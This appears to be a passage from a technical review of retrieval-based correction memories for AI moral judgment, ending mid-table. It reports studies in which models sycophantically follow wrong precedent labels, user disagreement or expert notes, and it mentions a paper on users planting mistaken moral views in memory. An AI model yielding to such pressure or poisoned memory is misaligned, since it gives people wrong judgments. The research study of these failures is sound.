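At a threshold of 0.875, about 5,000 of the 40,000 test questions had no matching entry, so *p* was about 35,000/40,000, which is coincidentally also 0.875. Overall accuracy was 86%. If T0 got 63% of the unmatched questions right, as it did on the whole test set, it must have got about 89% of the matched ones right. Friedrich and colleagues then used a separate set of examples to simulate users responding to the system's requests, which added about 3,000 entries for the kinds of questions that had no match.

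Since accuracy fell as the threshold rose, a loosely matching entry was on average better than none. That may not hold elsewhere, because the test questions were short general claims and the 29,825 entries in memory came from the same dataset. Friedrich and colleagues had also chosen those entries because they led to right answers on the separate set. The system therefore had many similar and helpful entries to draw on, unlike a new memory with a few dozen corrections from real users. A search by wording also has more chances to match on an irrelevant detail when the text is a long personal story.

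A fixed threshold is also sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. Rashid and Kellis ran the same embedding model on two services and got slightly different embeddings for identical texts. The average similarity between the two versions was 0.9947, but the differences significantly changed how often the right problem reached the top ten in the hardest mathematics searches. A correction that scores just above the 0.875 threshold could therefore stop applying after a change of service, even if the memory stays the same.

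### The errors that remain

Madaan and colleagues examined a random sample of cases from the rule-of-thumb task in which GPT-3's understanding statement did not match the one in the dataset. In 30% of them, the statement was acceptable but worded differently, and the verdict was correct. For example, GPT-3 wrote "telling a spouse your true feelings" where the dataset had "loving your partner". In another 50%, as with the forgetful 20-year-old, an unimportant detail had distracted the model, and in 18% the retriever had fetched an irrelevant correction.

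Those figures understate the retriever's share of the errors. Madaan and colleagues also attribute 30% of the "distracted" cases to bad retrieval, typically because the stored correction only partly fitted the new situation. These cases make up another 15% of the sample, bringing the total to 33%. Excluding the cases with acceptable wording, retrieval contributed to nearly half of the real errors. Madaan and colleagues report that GUD-IR reduces the number of irrelevant corrections, but the sample came from a task where the system was still wrong more than half the time with GUD-IR.

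In one example of a retrieval failure, someone looks up a high school ex-girlfriend on Instagram for the first time in two years and is glad they did, because she is "not as pretty as she used to be". The retriever finds a correction about looking at someone's social media, and the system answers "good". In the dataset, the question is about judging people by their physical attributes, and the answer is "bad".

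A higher threshold might not have prevented this error, because the writer did look at someone's social media and most of the description is about that. As with the dinner sentences, only a few words decide the verdict, while similarity depends on the whole text.

### Searching by principle

*IREA* (Han, Yeom and Kim, 2026), the most direct successor to GUD-IR, retrieves rules of thumb for stories that need a moral judgment. GUD-IR rewrites only the new situation, whereas IREA has a language model rewrite both the story and the rules as a situation and a behavior to judge. For example, a long story about a disrespectful friend becomes a situation (a friend repeatedly treats you with disrespect) and a behavior (avoiding the friend). A rule about such friendships becomes the same situation with the behavior "distancing yourself from that friend". An ordinary embedding model then compares the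 rewritten texts.

Han and colleagues compared IREA with plain embeddings and with HyDE, a 2022 method in which a language model writes an example of the document being sought and the system searches with that text. HyDE is similar to GUD-IR, but without the training. The table gives the percentage of searches with the E5 embedding model that found the right rule. Scruples is a dataset of personal dilemmas, and NormAd covers norms from different cultures.

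| Method | Scruples, ranked first | Scruples, in top ten | NormAd, ranked first | NormAd, in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embeddings | 21% | 49% | 21% | 71% |
| HyDE | 30% | 54% | 22% | 80% |
| IREA | 35% | 66% | 30% | 91% |

This is clear progress on the time-sheet problem, and it didn't require training a retriever. The rewriting model, GPT-4o-mini, needed only three examples for each kind of text. However, the gains depend on the embedding model. With a stronger one, LLM2Vec, IREA ranked the right rule first in 43% of the Scruples searches. On NormAd, it did no better than plain embeddings, and HyDE did much worse than either.

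The test also differs from a real correction memory because the store held a rule written for each story, which users' corrections would rarely provide. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these rules because Scruples has none. But only the rule written for a given story counted as right, so some of the "misses" may have been good rules written for other stories.

Retrieval is the weak point even with IREA. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters judged 58% of the Scruples stories correctly without a rule and 79% with the right one. With the rule that IREA ranked first, it judged 68% correctly, so IREA achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

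IREA may also help less with the dinner sentences. Rewriting would put the anniversary and the cheating in the "situation" part, where the difference is easier to see, but the system joins the two parts and compares them as one text, and the behavior would still be identical. Letting a language model rewrite the situation before the search is also risky. If the model takes "using again" to mean spending money, as GPT-3 did, the system will search for corrections about money and miss the one about drugs, even though the memory is supposed to fix this kind of misreading.

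### Asking a model which entries matter

Another approach is to have a language model read the stored entries and decide which ones matter. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) show why this may be necessary in *Keep It InMind*. In their main example, a user tells an assistant about a nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. The two messages share no words or topic, and the connection depends on knowing that macarons contain almond flour. GPT-5-mini handled 84% of 125 such requests correctly when the researchers put the relevant fact directly into the input, but the best of six memory systems that had to retrieve the fact managed 14.4%.

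These tasks are mostly about health, safety and practical matters, but corrections that add context have the same problem. Suppose a user has told the system that the neighbors' bedroom is behind one wall of a room. That correction matters when the user asks about practising drums in the room, even if the question doesn't mention the neighbors and the correction doesn't mention drums.

*Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces similarity search with a model called Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text. Jev reads each stored exchange together with the new request and estimates whether the exchange is needed for a good answer. With 241 exchanges in memory, Jev ranked the right one first in 84.8% of the tasks. A standard word-matching method did so in 1.6%, and a small embedding model in 0%.

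The contrast comes partly from how the researchers assembled the 125 tasks, because they used the same word-matching method and the same embedding model to discard candidates with an obvious match. The final answers are a fairer measure. GPT-5-mini handled 76% of the requests correctly with Jev's five best exchanges, close to the 84% it reached when given the right fact.

Reading every stored item costs more as the memory grows. Jev cost less than a cent per request to search 241 exchanges. At the same price per item, searching the Revision Transformer's 29,825 entries would cost about a dollar per verdict, although corrections are shorter than whole exchanges and should be cheaper to read. Replacing Jev with an ordinary chat model may make the search less accurate. On 20 of the tasks, Qwen3.5-9B placed the right exchange among the top 50 as often as Jev did, but it ranked that exchange first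 only 40% of the time, against 85% for Jev, because it rated too many others as somewhat useful.

A compromise that takes less computation is to have embeddings pick ten candidates and a language model choose among them. In experiments by Rashid and Kellis, this achieved between 5% and 63% of the additional first-place matches that a perfect choice from the ten would have produced in mathematics, and between 43% and 76% in the household tasks. The results varied greatly with the model making the choice. This method should suit the dinner sentences, since a language model can read the ending and notice that someone cheated. It would not help with the time sheet if the embeddings left the party out of the top ten. Nobody seems to have tested either method on moral corrections, where the model choosing the entry may have the same blind spots as the model giving the verdict.

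A retriever can also learn which entries are worth using. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) describes a system for spatial reasoning that ranks memories by both their similarity to the question and their record of helping with other questions. The memories it chose were less similar to the questions than those chosen by a system that relied on similarity (0.698 on average, compared with 0.792), but accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.8%. A program can check the answers to spatial questions, but a moral judgment model would have to rely on users to report whether a correction had improved its verdict, which most users don't do.

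Developers could also make the search easier by storing feedback as general principles. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a language model turns each piece of feedback into notes and files them under a general heading, such as deontological ethics, instead of under the task that prompted them. A new situation then only has to match the heading. But general notes lose detail each time a model rewrites them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents did better when they could keep their original experiences than when they had to merge them into general lessons. In a correction memory, keeping the original situation beside the principle would also let a person or a model see that the advice about special occasions came from someone's anniversary.

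## How a retrieved correction changes the verdict

After the retriever chooses an entry, the system adds text to the model's input, and only this text can change the verdict. MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer add different text in different places.

### What the model receives

In MemPrompt's word puzzles, the correction comes after the question and is labeled "clarification". If someone asks what is like "provident", the system attaches an earlier user's explanation that "like" asks for a synonym. The prompt opens with ten solved examples. Five of them include a clarification, and their answers start by naming the clarified task ("the synonym for provident is prudent").

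In the moral tasks, the system adds a sentence beginning "This question is about" to the end of the situation, without the label, and GPT-3 starts its answer with the same sentence. Three of the eight examples in the rule-of-thumb prompt and five of the nine in the category prompt contain such a sentence.

The added sentence is right in all of these examples, so none of them shows GPT-3 how to handle a correction that doesn't apply. Madaan and colleagues describe the component that joins the correction to the situation as a gate that allows irrelevant feedback to be ignored. In practice this gate is only the similarity threshold, and beyond that they rely on GPT-3 to attend to the relevant parts. But the examples teach GPT-3 to copy whatever feedback it receives, which may be one reason corrections that only partly fit misled it.

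The Revision Transformer needs no solved examples because T0 can already follow instructions. The system puts the entry before the question in one of two formats. The table shows both formats for the trumpet player example from the first section.

| Format | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| MemPrompt, moral tasks | Practising the trumpet at 1 pm. This question is about: making noise in the middle of the day. |
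| Revision Transformer, context sentence | Context: Noise in the middle of the day is fine. Question: Is it rude to practise the trumpet at 1 pm? Answer: |
| Revision Transformer, question and answer | Question: Is it rude to practise the drums at 12:30 pm? Answer: No. Question: Is it rude to practise the trumpet at 1 pm? Answer: |

Friedrich and colleagues explain their system with a context sentence about air travel and the environment, but their main experiments used the question-and-answer form. The 86% accuracy therefore came from showing T0 the answer to a similar question, and it is weak evidence of how well T0 would apply a principle.

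T0 answers in free text, so a program has to convert each answer into a verdict to check whether the entry changed it. This conversion causes some errors. T0 may answer "Shouldn't you do this?" with "No, you shouldn't" where the dataset has "Yes, you shouldn't". Friedrich and colleagues found that T0 often gave the right justification after the wrong "yes" or "no", so the scores may underestimate how well some corrections worked.

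### Storing a principle or a decided case

The two Revision Transformer formats correspond to two kinds of entry, principles and precedents. The model only has to work out whether a principle, such as "noise in the middle of the day is fine", covers the new situation, but with a precedent it also has to infer the reason for the earlier verdict.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, points out that past cases may support several rules equally well, and that a judge then chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Similarly, the verdict that it is okay to play drums at 12:30 pm could mean that midday noise is fine, or that people should put up with musicians practising. Both rules would allow a trumpet at 1 pm, but only the second would allow one at 11 pm. If a user stores only the verdict, the model has to choose between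 the rules using the same moral judgment the user was trying to correct.

Precedents have advantages too. Users can agree that a verdict was wrong without agreeing on why. Precedents should also be easier to retrieve, since the system compares one situation with another, whereas Han and colleagues had to match concrete stories to abstract rules. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes that experts, members of the public and language models build collections of decided cases to supplement written principles.

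A system can also use both precedents and corrections. Madaan and colleagues chose MemPrompt's solved examples for their similarity to the new situation, to serve as precedents, and still attached corrections to the situation. They report a consistent 10% improvement from the combination.

### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared past decisions with written rules directly. Their method has three steps:

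1. An embedding model retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the chosen precedents becomes the new decision. If there is a tie, the decision of the most similar case wins.

In the human-led version, people marked the cases on a web page. In the model-led version, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received the new case with one past case at a time and labeled the past case "relevant" or "not relevant". It never gave a verdict, but the prompt included the past decision, which could have biased its labels toward cases with a particular outcome.

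Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. The first was predicting whether the moderators of three Reddit forums had kept or removed a comment. The second was predicting how toxic, from 1 to 5, each of two groups of people would find a social media post. Both groups had seen toxic posts, but only one had been a target of them. For comparison, other participants and the same model made the decisions using the forum's published rules or a list of signs of toxicity. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points.

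| Group | People: precedents compared with rules | GPT-4 Turbo: precedents compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These differences are large, but the design of the comparison favors precedents. The two toxicity groups were separated because they rate posts differently, yet both used the same written guidelines, so only the past ratings contained information about each group's standards. Forum moderators also follow unwritten norms, which their decisions reflect but their published rules may not. Some samples were also tiny. The human results for r/Coronavirus, for example, come from one batch of ten comments.

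r/AmItheAsshole, the forum closest to everyday morality, was the only one where precedents made no clear difference. Its users judge one another's behavior, but the task was only to predict which comments the moderators removed. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because the moderators were lenient even in doubtful cases.

More important for a correction memory, the precedents improved accuracy in four of the five groups only when they were binding, meaning that the count in step 3 determined the outcome. After marking the precedents, participants also gave a decision of their own, which did not have to follow them. In those four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the rules. The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with the rules.

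In MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer, precedents and principles never bind the model, which can always give a different verdict. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions with the language model, because 15 cases would not fit in its input. They found that accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three retrieved cases, and the Revision Transformer normally uses one.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that makes precedents binding by removing the language model from the decision. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote if the new case is similar enough to meet it. Moderators change the policy by relabeling stored cases. A retrieved correction therefore always counts toward the verdict, but the system cannot detect when the retrieved case differs from the new one in the detail that matters.

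### Recorded decisions and facts push in opposite directions

A language model that makes the final decision could in principle notice such details. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what three recent models do with precedents. The models decided refund and claim requests, and the prompt included written policies and told the models to apply them.

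In one example, a customer asks Steam, an online game store, to refund a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, because an update removed a promised feature. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days for games played for less than 2 hours and leaves other requests to Steam's discretion. Without precedents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six tries.

Yao and colleagues then added three past cases, each a copy of the request with a few details changed. In one, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy rules out. In another, the customer's account had a ban that cancels the right to a refund. In the third, the customer had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. When all three were recorded as "deny", DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six tries. When they were recorded as "approve", it approved the request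 every time and mentioned the similar past cases in its reason.

The main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies, paraphrased from those of the US tax authority and companies such as Airbnb and Apple. All 65 were close calls that DeepSeek had approved in some tries and denied in others. For each request, one researcher wrote three similar cases to approve under the policy and three to deny. DeepSeek then decided each request six times in every combination of facts and recorded decisions. The table gives the percentage of requests it approved, which was 55.1% without precedents.

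| Decision recorded for the precedents | Precedents with approvable facts | Precedents with deniable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The effect of the recorded decisions is the difference between the top and bottom rows, averaged over the two columns:

½ × [(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = 41.7 points

The facts had the opposite effect. When the precedents had no recorded decisions, approvable facts lowered the approval rate by 26.2 points compared with deniable facts. This is likely because the request looks worse beside cases that clearly meet the rules. For example, three hours of play stands out more when every other customer played for less than two.

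Because of this, a precedent with the correct decision attached can make the model less likely to reach that decision. Given three cases correctly recorded as approved, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests, fewer than with no precedents. A user who stores a clear case of acceptable behavior might therefore make the model harsher on a less clear one.

To check whether DeepSeek was noticing real weaknesses in the requests, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of them from the written policy. The facts had about the same effect on requests the people would approve (−24.6 points) as on those they would deny (−23.3). In the first group, approvable precedents moved DeepSeek away from the human answer. The experiment can't show whether DeepSeek inferred from the precedents what the request lacked or applied a higher standard after seeing good cases.

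GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed the same pattern on the 65 requests: the recorded decisions had an effect of 32.7 points and the facts had an effect of −21.0. In a separate test with 34 requests under invented policies, the recorded decisions moved approval by 53.7 points in DeepSeek, 31.2 in Luna and 30.9 in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The position of the precedents in the conversation made no detectable difference. In a paired comparison, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. However, reasoning also made DeepSeek deny many more requests when it was shown no precedents, which may account for part of the reduction.

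These are all policy decisions, so applying the results to moral verdicts is an inference. Both kinds of task involve a short description, a choice between a few answers, and similar past cases with their outcomes. But moral judgment models usually have no written policy to apply, which might make them rely more on precedents. They might also rely on precedents less, if their training already strongly favors one answer.

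If the results do carry over, they weaken the case for expecting the model to act as a second check on relevance. Friedrich and colleagues based that expectation on T0 ignoring a sentence about pollution when the question was about speed. In the Steam example, each precedent differed from the request in a detail that was decisive under the policy, but DeepSeek still followed the recorded decisions. The dinner sentences from the previous section also differ in a decisive detail, so a stored verdict that it is reasonable to expect an anniversary dinner could easily sway the model's judgment of the speaker who cheated.

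### Less similar precedents and clearer cases

The recorded decisions had much less influence when the precedents were less similar. In another run, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek precedents written for a different request under the same policy. Switching the decisions moved approval by 9 points, compared with 43 in the same run when the precedents were near-copies of the request. The facts still had an effect of −22 points.

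The stored verdict on drumming should influence a verdict on drumming at a slightly different time, but it may have little effect on a verdict about running a lawnmower at noon. Storing the principle about midday noise might help more with the lawnmower case, although Yao and colleagues did not test principles.

The effect was also small on clearer cases. On 72 requests from outside the main selection, mostly ones that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, the recorded decisions moved approval by 4 points, narrowly missing the significance threshold that Yao and colleagues had set in advance. On requests that DeepSeek always denied without the recorded decisions, the effect was almost zero.

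This test used precedents from other requests, which had little effect even on close calls (11.5 points), so it is weak evidence that precedents sway only close calls. Luna's results suggest that near-copies of a request can also sway decisions that aren't close. On 45 requests that Luna had decided the same way in all six tries without precedents, switching the decisions on near-copies moved approval by 27.2 points.

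A correction memory has to change verdicts on which the model is already decided, because these include the mistakes it makes every time. An effect of 27 points suggests that precedents can correct some of these mistakes but would leave most of them in place.

Yao and colleagues also tried 24 cases with a definite answer, such as whether a purchase fell within a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9% right without precedents, 93.8% with correctly decided precedents and 81.2% with wrongly decided ones. The difference between correct and wrong precedents was not statistically significant. Wrong precedents did not make DeepSeek less accurate than it was without any, perhaps because it could check the answer by counting the days, a kind of check that few moral questions allow.

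### Re-deciding stored cases before showing them

If recorded decisions have so much influence, a wrong one can spread to new cases. Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard against this. Before the system showed DeepSeek a past case, a verifier (either a separate call to DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5) decided that case again from its facts. The verifier's decision replaced the recorded one.

The store contained 468 past cases under the invented policies, and the researchers reversed some of the decisions. They had set a goal in advance that, with a quarter of the decisions reversed at random, the safeguard should remove at least 70% of the resulting shift in new decisions. It removed an estimated 31–50%, depending on the verifier and on how many cases it checked individually.

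This measure also included the verifiers' own mistakes, which affected new decisions even when every record was right. In a further analysis, Yao and colleagues measured only how far new decisions moved toward the reversed records. The table shows the results, in percentage points, when a quarter of the records were wrong.

| What DeepSeek received with each new request | Random errors | Errors in the cases retrieved most readily |
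|---|---|---|
| Past cases with the recorded decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Past cases without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Past cases with a verifier's decisions | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

By this measure, the verifiers removed most of the harm. Telling DeepSeek to work out the decisions itself was much less effective, and did not help against errors in the cases that the search ranked highest. When the errors were random, leaving out the decisions worked about as well as using a verifier.

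However, this safeguard is a poor fit for a correction memory, because users store corrections when the model's own verdicts are wrong. If the same model re-decides the drum case from its facts, it will probably return "rude" again and erase the correction. A different model may make the same mistake or disagree with the user for other reasons. A moral verifier would also lack two advantages present in the refund test, where written policies gave the verifiers a standard to apply and DeepSeek had confirmed the decisions on 288 of the 468 cases beforehand.

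### From ignoring moral feedback to following it

Earlier research suggested a different problem, that models make too little use of moral feedback. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, studied three small models with seven or eight billion weights. One task used questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people is forgetful when the text doesn't say. The right answer is that nobody can tell. For five rounds, a larger model commented on the small model's answer without giving the solution, and the small model tried again.

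The feedback improved the answers. On questions about age, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 98.8%. But a general instruction to avoid stereotypes, combined with the model's own step-by-step reasoning, did just as well (99.3%). When the model had both its own reasoning and the feedback, it relied more on the reasoning. Liu and colleagues measured this by removing each part from the input and calculating how much less likely the desired answer became.

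They also compared the models' internal activity with the activity produced by a sentence stating the right answer or the reason for it. In a second task, continuing a text without toxic language, removing the feedback made no difference to this comparison. Their conclusion that the models can't use external feedback effectively seems too strong, since feedback more than halved Mistral's toxicity score, from 0.053 to 0.022. The results better support the finding that a model's own reasoning can make a correction less effective. With both, the toxicity score was 0.029, slightly worse than with feedback alone.

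In a further test, one sentence replaced the feedback, giving either the right answer or the reason the stereotyped answers were wrong. Mistral then scored at least 98% on all four kinds of bias tested. Short corrections can evidently work very well when written for the exact question, but a correction memory can rarely guarantee that match.

Later results give little sign that models ignore outside help. An ordinary Llama model made good use of the moral diagnoses that Chen and colleagues added to its input, and the 2026 models in the refund study followed recorded decisions even when these contradicted the written policy. The question now is whether models can tell good corrections from bad ones.

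In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) had nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, answer two-option questions. The models then answered again with a note saying that experts or most people favored one option, without giving reasons. On factual questions, notes favoring the right answer corrected 40.2% of wrong answers, while notes favoring the wrong answer made 31.8% of right answers wrong. On moral questions, the two figures were almost the same, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

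Neither asking the models to reason first nor telling them to judge independently helped them tell the two kinds of note apart. The first made them follow both kinds more often, and the second made them follow both less often.

The moral half of the experiment has a problem. Before seeing any note, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, which is what guessing would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, "right" and "wrong" notes should affect it equally, so equal figures are to be expected. Kim and Flanigan found that confident answers were also easy to overturn, but that doesn't solve the problem. The stronger models that Machidon and colleagues tested usually agreed with the human majority, so repeating the experiment with such models might well give a different result.

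*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with Kim and Flanigan's, using questions about images. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, all the models except Qwen-VL-Max became significantly less accurate after a user disagreed with their first answers.

If a user says only that the model is wrong, the model has nothing to evaluate except the user's authority. MemPrompt's corrections describe what the moral question is about, and a rule of thumb gives a reason, so a model has at least some chance of detecting that a correction is mistaken or doesn't apply. Reasons can also make a bad correction more persuasive. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examines this risk with simulated users who argue for a mistaken moral view in earlier conversations.

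## Accuracy gains, and how they compare with changing the model's weights

A correction raises accuracy only if a user gives it, the retriever finds it and the model applies it. The MemPrompt and Revision Transformer papers measured the combined effect of these steps on moral questions. Their models, GPT-3 and T0, are long out of date, so the exact size of the gains is mostly of historical interest. The reasons some gains were large and others small are more likely to hold for newer models.

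### MemPrompt's gains

Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt on 1,000 situations from Delphi's data. With category corrections, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0%, and with rules of thumb it rose from 34.4% to 45.2%. The relative gains are 24% and 31%, although the paper reports both as over 25%. The memory cut GPT-3's errors by 23% in the category task and 16% in the rule-of-thumb task.

With 1,000 situations, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so luck in the choice of situations can't explain the gains. But the scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of each word. At a temperature of about 0.7, accuracy varied by around 10 points from one run to the next, nearly as much as the memory added. Madaan and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 0. This makes the results repeatable, but a slightly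 different prompt might still have produced a much smaller gain.

GPT-3 also started from a very low accuracy, 34.4% in the rule-of-thumb task. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (good, okay and bad) would score about 33% if all three were equally common. Madaan and colleagues deliberately made that task hard by drawing its situations from the longest 1% in the dataset.

The same method helped much more with word puzzles, because understanding the question was nearly enough to solve them. The share of questions about word meanings and sounds that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37% to 98%. In moral judgments, a model that knows a situation is about loyalty still has to decide whether the person was disloyal, and correcting the category doesn't help much with that.

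For the word puzzles, Madaan and colleagues also tried skipping the search and filling the prompt with the most recent corrections. This reached 80% accuracy, so about 70% of the improvement came without any retrieval. They couldn't run this comparison on the moral tasks because the solved examples already took up most of GPT-3's input, which was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from category corrections came from finding the right one, and how much would have come from showing GPT-3 any corrections at all. Current models accept far longer inputs, so a developer with a few hundred corrections could now run the comparison easily.

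### How the gains grew with feedback

In the category task, accuracy rose as the memory filled. Madaan and colleagues varied how often the simulated user responded to errors. Accuracy rose sharply at the start when responses were frequent and more slowly when they were rare, but the understanding statements eventually became about as accurate with rare feedback as with frequent feedback.

GPT-3's average score without a memory leveled off after about 200 situations, while MemPrompt's kept improving. The leveling off probably means little, since GPT-3 alone cannot learn from one situation to the next and its average was bound to settle. MemPrompt's continued improvement is better evidence that the corrections were working.

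How long a real system would take to catch up depends on how often people complain. The number of entries after *n* situations is roughly

entries ≈ *n* × error rate × reporting rate

If the model is wrong half the time and users report half of its errors, 1,000 situations produce about 250 memory entries. If users report only 1% of the errors, collecting 250 entries takes 50,000 situations. A more accurate model fills its memory more slowly because users have fewer errors to report.

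The rule-of-thumb result may not depend on this gradual growth. The paper describes GUD-IR, the retriever for that task, as searching corrections taken from the training data. If Madaan and colleagues ran the test that way, the memory already held many corrections when the first situation came in, and the 45.2% is weak evidence of how a new system would perform in its first weeks.

### The Revision Transformer's gains

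Friedrich and colleagues report much larger improvements. They used the Norm Bank's general claims, which require a yes or no answer, and tested three versions of the memory with T0. They also tested the largest memory with two sizes of Bloom, an openly available language model. The table shows their results beside MemPrompt's.

| Model and type of entry | Entries | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with memory | Share of errors removed |
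|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, categories | Grows during the test | 48.3% | 60.0% | 23% |
| GPT-3, rules of thumb | Not stated | 34.4% | 45.2% | 16% |
| T0, questions with answers | 398,468 | 63% | 86% | 62% |
| T0, questions with answers | 29,825 | 63% | 86% | 62% |
| T0, questions with answers | 32,912 | 63% | 91% | 76% |
| Bloom, 3 billion weights | 398,468 | 67% | 82% | 45% |
| Bloom, 176 billion weights | 398,468 | 71% | 90% | 66% |

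The small Bloom model with a memory did better than the large one without one, although the large one has almost 60 times as many weights. The large model gained more from the same entries, removing a larger share of its errors even though it started with fewer. This suggests that stronger models make better use of what the retriever finds.

The Revision Transformer and MemPrompt were tested on different tasks with different kinds of memory, so the table doesn't show that the Revision Transformer is the better design. The Revision Transformer's task has two outcomes instead of three and uses short claims instead of personal stories. Its entries also include the answer to a similar question, while MemPrompt's describe only what the question is about. Its largest memory held 398,468 entries, the entire training set of general claims that Jiang and colleagues compiled for Delphi.

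The second T0 result, in which 7.5% of the entries did as well as all of them, doesn't answer that last objection, because Friedrich and colleagues needed the full memory to find that 7.5%. They ran it on a validation set, a separate collection of claims with known answers, and kept only the entries that led to right answers. To repeat this, a developer would need all 398,468 entries and the right answers to tens of thousands of further claims. Someone who collects corrections from users has neither, and can't know in advance which corrections will prove useful.

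The 7.5% figure also depends on the size of the validation set. T0 received at most one entry per claim, so with 39,606 validation claims the method could keep at most 39,606 entries. It kept 29,825, about three quarters of that maximum. With a validation set a tenth of the size, it would have kept fewer than 4,000, and nobody knows how well T0 would have done with those. The result is good evidence that most of the full memory was redundant, but it can't be used to estimate how many corrections a system needs.

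### Checking the last five points

The third memory added only about 3,000 entries to the second, but accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. The earlier formula for overall accuracy, *A* = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*, can be used to check this gain. Before the addition, the share of claims with an entry (*p*) was 0.875. T0's accuracy was about 0.89 on those claims (*a*) and, by assumption, 0.63 on the rest (*b*).

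According to Friedrich and colleagues, the new entries provided a match for about 3,000 of the 5,000 claims that had none. That raises *p* to about 0.95:

*A* = 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.63 ≈ 0.88

The predicted accuracy is 88%, three points less than Friedrich and colleagues report. The test set has 39,440 claims, so a five-point gain requires nearly 2,000 more correct answers. T0 should already have been right about roughly 1,900 of the 3,000 newly matched claims, which leaves about 1,100 errors for the new entries to fix. Fixing all of them would raise accuracy to only 89%.

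The unmatched claims may have been harder than average, which would have given T0 more errors to fix. But the new matches could explain the whole gain only if T0 had been right about just a third of those claims, which is worse than guessing between yes and no. Rounding in the published percentages could explain only part of the difference.

It seems more likely that the new entries also improved answers to claims that already had a match. T0 receives only the most similar entry, so a new entry can displace an old one that was misleading. The paper's description of its setup supports this, since it says the additions were validation claims that the system still got wrong, though elsewhere the paper describes them as context for claims without a match. If the additions did target mistakes, about 3,000 entries added five points, while the 368,643 entries that separate the first memory from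 the second had added nothing. That would be encouraging for correction memories, because users also tend to give feedback when the system is wrong.

Rearranging the formula gives the gain over the model alone:

*A* − *b* = *p* × (*a* − *b*)

The gain is therefore the share of cases with a matching entry multiplied by how much an entry helps, *a* − *b*. For T0, that difference was about 0.26. A recently started memory whose entries help just as much but match only 5% of new cases would raise accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Users might hardly notice that overall, though those who asked about a matched case could see a clear improvement.

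### Changing single judgments in the weights

The obvious alternative is to put the correction into the model. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, compared five ways of changing a model's moral judgments. They ran the experiments in 2024 on GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion weights. The methods were:

- Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the new judgment. The version in this test changed only one layer of the network.
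- LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Developers can attach or detach these like a plug-in.
- ROME (rank-one model editing), which was invented for changing facts. It calculates a small change to the layer that the method associates with recalling the fact and adds it to the weights.
- SERAC, which stores edits outside the model. A classifier decides whether a new input falls within the scope of an edit, and if it does, a second model answers instead of the original.
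- IKE (in-context knowledge editing), which adds demonstrations of the new judgment to the model's input.

ROME changes a layer's table of weights from *W* to *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are two lists of numbers. This adds *uᵢ* × *vⱼ* to the weight in row *i* and column *j*. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 2,000 numbers therefore determine a million changes. LoRA adds a sum of several products like *uv*ᵀ, which training adjusts gradually.

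SERAC and IKE do not change the original weights, and IKE works much like MemPrompt. The experiment therefore also compares correction memories with changes to the weights on a small scale.

The dataset has about 1,200 edits for specific actions, which Ripa and Davies generated with GPT-4 and divided equally among four ethical theories. Each edit consists of an action, a verb, the usual judgment and an unusual replacement. One edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They chose unusual replacements because they reasoned that a method able to push a model away from conventional morality should also manage the more sensible changes people would want.

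Ripa and Davies then checked whether the model now ranked the new word first, both with the original wording and with two kinds of paraphrase. An action paraphrase might replace "cheating" with "committing academic dishonesty", and a relation paraphrase might replace "demonstrates" with "showcases". The table gives the average scores across the four theories.

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
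|---|---|---|---|
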